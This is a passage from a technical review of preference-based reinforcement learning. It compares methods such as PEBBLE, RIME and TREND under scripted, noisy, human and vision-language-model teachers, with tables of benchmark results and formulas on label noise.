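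The scripted teacher depends on the kind of reward that the benchmarks supply. With a dense reward, almost any two clips have different totals, so the teacher can rank two clumsy attempts by tiny differences in distance from the goal. If the reward were 1 for success and 0 otherwise, two failed attempts would tie, however close one of them came. Metcalf and colleagues point out a similar case, in which the reward is a constant penalty for each step. All clips of the same length then have the same total, so the scripted teacher can't tell them apart, although a person watching could.

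The benchmarks therefore test preference learning on tasks that already have a good hand-written reward, and the teacher's answers come from that reward. Preference learning is meant to replace the work of designing it. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) calls the scripted teacher a compromise that relies on privileged rewards, and replaces it with a small language model. It also found that pairs with no significant difference in the replay buffer make queries ambiguous, a problem that an oracle hides because it always has an answer. Driss and colleagues, who tested PB² with a teacher that makes mistakes on similar clips, make the same criticism.

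A good score in simulation may also be a poor guide to performance in the real world. In the *SENIOR* experiments, six methods learned to open a door in simulation, and all succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. On a physical arm, with 20 attempts each, SENIOR succeeded in 85 per cent, PEBBLE in 50, RUNE in 40 and QPA in 30. RUNE and QPA were perfect in simulation but did worse than PEBBLE on the robot. With 20 attempts, a gap of 10 or 20 points could be chance, but the test shows that a ranking in simulation is of little use when the scores are all near 100 per cent.

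### Gains that belong to a combination

RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net are all built on PEBBLE, as Muslimani and Taylor note, so each published result measures the gain from an addition to PEBBLE. These results don't show whether the additions work together. *SENIOR* tested RUNE's bonus with and without Meta-Reward-Net. Meta-Reward-Net alone added 1 point to PEBBLE's average success rate, RUNE alone added 7, and the two together added 17, so Meta-Reward-Net added 10 points when the agent already had RUNE's bonus. The interaction might be noise, since each average rests on thirty runs with large spreads. Metcalf and colleagues describe REED, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net as complementary and suggest combining them, but a full test of the four additions would need 16 combinations on every task and budget.

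### Shared sets of human answers

Other benchmarks fix the labels as well as the tasks. Uni-RLHF, published in 2024, provides a platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback, a large set of crowdsourced labels for more than 30 tasks, and standard implementations of offline methods. Because the labels come from people, the teacher doesn't get an unrealistic advantage from dense rewards. Research groups can also all train on the same labels. Kim and colleagues' human labels for Preference Transformer are now used in the same way on a smaller scale.

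Bai and colleagues used those labels to test the offline version of STAR. One baseline was IPL, Hejna and Sadigh's method, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The ranking still depended on the task. On the mazes, STAR averaged 58.7, Preference Transformer 49.4 and IPL 16.7. On four robot-arm datasets, IPL scored 79.3, STAR 77.0 and Preference Transformer 74.7. On Meta-World, Gao and colleagues found that IPL consistently lagged behind.

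Sharing labels doesn't remove every difference between groups. Bai and colleagues trained only STAR and IPL themselves, and their scores for Preference Transformer match those Kim and colleagues had published, so the comparison mixes results from different code. A fixed dataset also leaves out much of what PEBBLE, RUNE and QPA were designed to improve, because the agent can't explore and a query rule can only choose among already labelled pairs.

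## Wrong answers and human teachers

People make mistakes, and Lee and colleagues measured how such mistakes affect learning in B-Pref. PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers, which give some wrong answers. The Equal and Skip teachers hurt performance far less.

### What mistaken answers cost

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues measured these effects in the experiments for *RIME*, their method for learning from unreliable labels. On Quadruped, PEBBLE's average return over five runs was 620 with the oracle, 743 with the Equal teacher and 776 with the Skip teacher. Wrong labels lowered performance. The table shows the scores, again over five runs, as the share of wrong labels rose and each budget stayed fixed. Scores are returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates in per cent for the other two tasks.

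| Task | Labels | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | RIME, 10% wrong | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 500 | 749 | 490 | 230 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, walk | 2,000 | 292 | 171 | 125 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 93 | 22 | 18 | 100 | 92 | 39 |
| Hammer a screw | 20,000 | 37 | 20 | 16 | 47 | 41 | 2 |

Some loss is unavoidable, because an unreliable answer carries less information. If the teacher errs at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a label carries at most

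$$1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. That is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.28 at 20, 0.12 at 30 and 0.03 at 40. But lost information explains only part of PEBBLE's decline. By this formula, 20,000 labels with 20 per cent errors hold slightly more information than 10,000 labels with 10 per cent errors. PEBBLE's success rate at pressing the button was 26 per cent with the first set and 93 with the second. RIME reached 92 per cent with only 10,000 labels at the 20 per cent error rate, so the correct labels were sufficient. PEBBLE's reward model must have learned something false from the wrong ones.

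### Why a few errors do so much damage

The cross-entropy loss gives wrong labels extra weight. If the reward model gives the better clip a probability of 0.99, the gradient on each step's predicted reward has a magnitude of 0.99 for a wrong label and 0.01 for a correct one. A network with 100,000 weights can fit the wrong label by memorising the pair, which distorts the rewards of similar steps, and relabelling then spreads the distortion through the replay buffer. The problem is worse when there are few labels. In a first session of 50 labels with 10 per cent errors, about five are wrong, and there may be no correct labels on similar pairs to counteract them.

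Techniques that save labels also add risks. Choosing queries by disagreement can raise the error rate, because it often favours close pairs, which people find hard to judge. SURF's pseudo-labels can then copy an error to pairs that no teacher has seen. Cheng and colleagues tested the older methods with the Mistake teacher at five error rates from 10 to 30 per cent, with ten runs each. They at least doubled the budgets at the higher rates. The table shows averages over all five rates.

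| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah, run | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped, walk | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Press a button | 50 | 43 | 27 | 43 | 86 |
| Sweep into a target | 19 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Hammer a screw | 26 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 42 |

PEBBLE beat all three of its label-saving successors on every task. The differences on the manipulation tasks are small relative to the spread between runs, but SURF's collapse on Walker is not. Li and colleagues also found that SURF was often the worst method on Cheetah, and they too suspect that the pseudo-labels are the cause. The two groups disagree about RUNE, which was the steadiest method in Li's tests.

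Softening the labels has brought little or no clear gain in tests. Lee and colleagues replaced each label $\mu$ with $0.9\mu + 0.05$ and found a marginal gain on Walker with 500 queries. Cheng and colleagues found no clear gain on any of four tasks when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. Softening helps little because it barely reduces a wrong label's push, from 0.99 to 0.94 in the example above. Lee and colleagues present it as the adjustment from 2017, but Christiano and colleagues describe an allowance for random answers in the predictor, which would cut the same push to 0.15. These results therefore don't count against the 2017 adjustment.

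### RIME: filtering out suspect labels

RIME relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is therefore more likely to be wrong. RIME changes PEBBLE in two places.

1. During the exploration phase, the reward model learns to predict the novelty reward, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. PEBBLE keeps only the policy from this phase and starts a new critic, which then learns from a reward model fitted to a few noisy labels and can ruin the policy. RIME carries over the policy, the critic and the reward model together.
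2. Whenever the reward model trains, the system computes $-\ln p$ for each label, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer.
3. Labels below a lower threshold count as trustworthy and train the model as usual.
4. Labels above an upper threshold of 6.9, which means that $p$ is less than 0.001, train the model with the answer reversed.
5. The model ignores the labels in between, although they may pass the test later.

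The lower threshold comes from a bound. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above $\rho = 0.2$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least 0.82, so a wrong answer gets at most 0.18 and has a loss of at least 1.71. For small $\rho$ this bound is roughly $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$. RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels that it used in the last update and adds a margin:

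$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and the weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin protects correct labels on new behaviour, which can also have a high loss. On Walker with 30 per cent errors, RIME scored 741 with this margin, while the best of five fixed thresholds scored 468.

Both parts of RIME contributed. On Walker, with 1,000 labels and again 30 per cent errors, its score fell from 741 to 457 without the carried-over networks and to 492 without the lower threshold. PEBBLE scored 431. On the button task, with 20,000 labels, the lower threshold mattered more, and removing it cut the success rate from 80 to 35 per cent. A simpler rule that drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss reached 74 per cent on the button task and nearly matched RIME on Quadruped.

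RIME still needs more labels as the error rate rises. With a fixed budget and 30 per cent errors, it was no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped or hammering. Doubling the budget raised its Quadruped score from 117 to 301, against 165 for PEBBLE. More labels stop helping much at even higher error rates. On Walker, 1,000 labels gave a return of 647 with 35 per cent errors, 498 with 40 per cent and 164 with 45 per cent. Ten times as many labels raised the return at 40 per cent errors only to 555.

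### Errors that a filter can't see

RIME's final loss thresholds suggest a weakness in its filter. On Walker, the threshold settled at 0.97, so the filter accepted any answer to which the model gave a probability above 0.38. On the button task, it settled at 0.71, which corresponds to a minimum probability of 0.49, so the filter kept almost only labels that agreed with the model. When the model rates a pair as even, either answer has a loss of 0.69 and passes, so the filter can't catch errors on the pairs that disagreement or entropy sampling may select.

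Li and colleagues tested this by placing errors where they thought people would make them. One of their teachers gives wrong answers on the pairs whose predicted totals are closest. On Cheetah, with 30 per cent of answers wrong, RIME's return was 182 with this teacher and 473 with random errors. With 40 per cent wrong, the returns were 2 and 309. On Walker, though, this teacher's errors did less harm than random ones at three of the four error rates. RIME also usually did better on Walker when errors fell on clips with similar states and actions than when they were random, probably because confusing two nearly identical clips teaches the reward model little that is false. Errors that combined similarity with the model's uncertainty were among the most harmful.

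Li and colleagues' results favour RIME on Walker and Quadruped, although they conclude from how often it failed to come first that methods without a filter beat it in most settings. They compared four methods, so RIME would fail to come first in 75 per cent of cases if all four were equally good. It failed to come first in 63 per cent of cases on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. RIME did do badly on Cheetah, where the figure was 94 per cent. Cheetah was also the one task on which RIME didn't beat PEBBLE in its own paper.

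A filter that relies on the model's own predictions can reinforce the model's mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by training three reward models that choose labels for one another. In each batch, each model selects the 60 per cent of labels on which its loss is lowest and passes them to the next model, with the third passing its selection to the first. The agent also starts by imitating one to three expert demonstrations. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, TREND succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering, in five runs each. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse, even with the same demonstrations.

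On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely at this error rate. Exchanging labels alone raised the success rate to about 40 per cent, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90. On hammering, exchanging labels reduced the share of wrong labels in training from 40 to about 20 per cent. These are the best published results at such an error rate, but they require somebody who can demonstrate the task. The 60 per cent share also happens to suit a 40 per cent error rate, and a designer with human teachers won't know the rate in advance.

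### Teachers who disagree with one another

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 annotators with random levels of consistency, short-sightedness and carelessness, and sent each query to one of them at random. Its reward model turns each step into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden numbers and computes the reward from a sample. A strong penalty keeps this distribution close to a standard normal distribution, which narrows the range of rewards so that contradictory labels change them less. The method trains an ensemble of these models and gives the most weight to those whose distributions move furthest from the standard normal, which it treats as the most confident.

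When added to PEBBLE, the method recovered much of the performance lost to the inconsistent annotators on locomotion and manipulation tasks. It doesn't track which annotator gave which answer, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that it needs about 100 times as many labels as their own method, too many for a single human teacher to provide.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do track this. They give each teacher $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and change the predictor to

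$$\hat P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

If the first clip's total predicted reward is 2 higher than the second's, the model predicts that a teacher with a trust value of 1 picks the first clip with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.5 for a trust value of 0 and 0.12 for a value of −1. Training adjusts the trust values together with the reward model. A random teacher's value moves towards zero, and the value of a teacher who consistently picks the worse clip becomes negative, so even that teacher's answers become useful. The teachers needn't label the same pairs.

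The formula does not distinguish a good reward with correct trust values from the reversed reward with every trust value reversed. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start the reward model at zero everywhere and the teachers at equal trust, so that the majority decides the direction. In simulations with three reliable teachers and one contrary one, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs, but in only 36 per cent when it started with a large random reward. With three contrary teachers and one reliable one, it always learned the reversed reward.

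They then added the method to PEBBLE and tested it with four simulated teachers on three of the four control tasks. It learned strong policies where plain PEBBLE's performance collapsed, and it beat RIME when one of the four teachers was contrary, meaning that it always answered backwards. RIME wasn't designed for that case, and few real teachers behave that way. A more common problem is that people want different things. This method assumes one true reward, so it would treat a minority who prefer a slower gait as unreliable. The mixture model of Yuan and colleagues is better suited to such differences.

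### What people's answers look like

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues got quite good labels from human contractors, who spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. On the robot tasks, their labels were worth at least half as much as the scripted teacher's. By the formula above, a label worth half a perfect one implies an error rate of about 10 per cent. The team had also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the true reward, because people can't see forces in a video. Later benchmarks may be less careful to score only what a teacher can see.

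The *RIME* experiments gave a much worse figure, with nearly 40 per cent of answers contradicting an expert's hand-written backflip reward. Five students with no background in robotics taught a Hopper to do backflips, using 100 queries in sessions of ten. Labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including waiting. Each student judged clips from a RIME agent and a PEBBLE agent in mixed order, without knowing which was which. RIME still learned repeated backflips and did far better than PEBBLE. With random errors at that rate, RIME had reached only about half the possible return on Walker, even with ten times as many labels. The students' answers must therefore have been more useful than the 40 per cent suggests, either because they erred mostly on close pairs or because the hand-written reward is itself a poor measure of a half-finished backflip.

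Other studies support the second explanation. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward on two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60 per cent of the time on one dataset and 55 per cent on the other. The paper calls this noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time, so the teachers may have been judging something that the reward leaves out. In the human study for *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers labelled clips with the true total reward shown above each one, to help with unclear pairs. On some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

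The gap between human and scripted labels can be small when a task has a visible goal, such as opening a drawer, because it leaves less room for interpretation than a task like walking well. Luu and colleagues collected labels from four people outside robotics for four Meta-World datasets and compared them with scripted labels, using their video-based method. The success rates differed by less than two points on every dataset. On a Walker dataset with human labels from an earlier study, the score was 91 with human labels and 108 with scripted ones.

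The scripted teachers in B-Pref therefore capture only part of how people differ from an oracle. Their random errors are independent of what the clips show, whereas people's mistakes probably cluster on similar pairs, and some of their supposed mistakes are genuine preferences. Scripted teachers also answer instantly and without fatigue. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) limits feedback by time instead of number of queries, which is closer to the real constraint on human teachers. Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of clips and the other for comparing groups. They found the pairwise tool easier to use, although the paper reports that group comparisons gave more useful feedback.

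Some methods can also make the questions easier. *CRED* (2026) designs the scenes in which the robot acts as well as choosing the pairs. In its study, 25 participants answered six queries per task and found the method's questions easier to judge and less tiring than those of the alternatives. These studies and Muslimani and Taylor's, which had 16 participants, cover only a few dozen people in total, many from universities.

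### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can answer queries in place of a person. RL-VLM-F, published by Wang, Sun and colleagues in 2024, gives such a model a description of the task and two images of the agent's behaviour, and asks which image is closer to the goal. If the model finds no difference, the system skips the pair. Each answer costs very little, so the main question is how often the answers are right.

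Huang and colleagues tested the approach with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. In the drawer-opening task, 36 per cent of its labels were wrong. RL-VLM-F succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and TREND's exchange of labels and demonstrations raised this to about 90 per cent. In the hammering and button-pressing tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and every method struggled.

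Li and colleagues measured the error rates of three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025. In a pole-balancing task, where the pole's angle makes the answer clear, the models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters were wrong 46, 7 and 0.8 per cent of the time. In a task where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, they were wrong 46, 36 and 30 per cent of the time, and no agent learned the task. The ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal.

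The type of error mattered as well as the number. The pole-balancing agent still did reasonably well when trained on the smallest model's labels, with a return of −201 (higher is better), but failed completely with the same share of random errors, with a return of −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on images that looked alike, so the agent could still learn the right behaviour from the labels on clearly different images.

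These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, especially on tasks that depend on seeing depth or small gaps, so error rates of 30 to 50 per cent are a poor guide to what a designer can expect. The trend on pole-balancing suggests that near-perfect answers are possible when the goal is visible in a single image.

A designer can also limit the damage from wrong labels by changing how the labels are used. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) turns them into potential shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy, while a simple reward for success defines the goal. On a door-opening task with a simulated labeller, more accurate labels made learning faster. Labels that were wrong more than half the time slowed the start, but even those agents eventually outperformed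 one trained on the success reward alone. The method requires a reliable signal of success, which tasks such as doing a backflip or walking with a natural gait don't have.

If a model judges a task well, a designer can simply ask it for 20,000 comparisons, and pseudo-labels and careful query selection matter much less. If it judges the task badly, more answers may not help, because the model is likely to repeat the same mistake on every similar pair, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. Human answers are then most valuable on the pairs the model gets wrong. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines model labels with a small number of human ones and reports that this halves the human feedback needed for the same performance. *PrefCLM* (2024) pools the judgements of several language models and lets users state what they want. Its ten participants were more satisfied with the robot's behaviour when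 they could do so, which suggests that users' wishes still matter when models make the comparisons.
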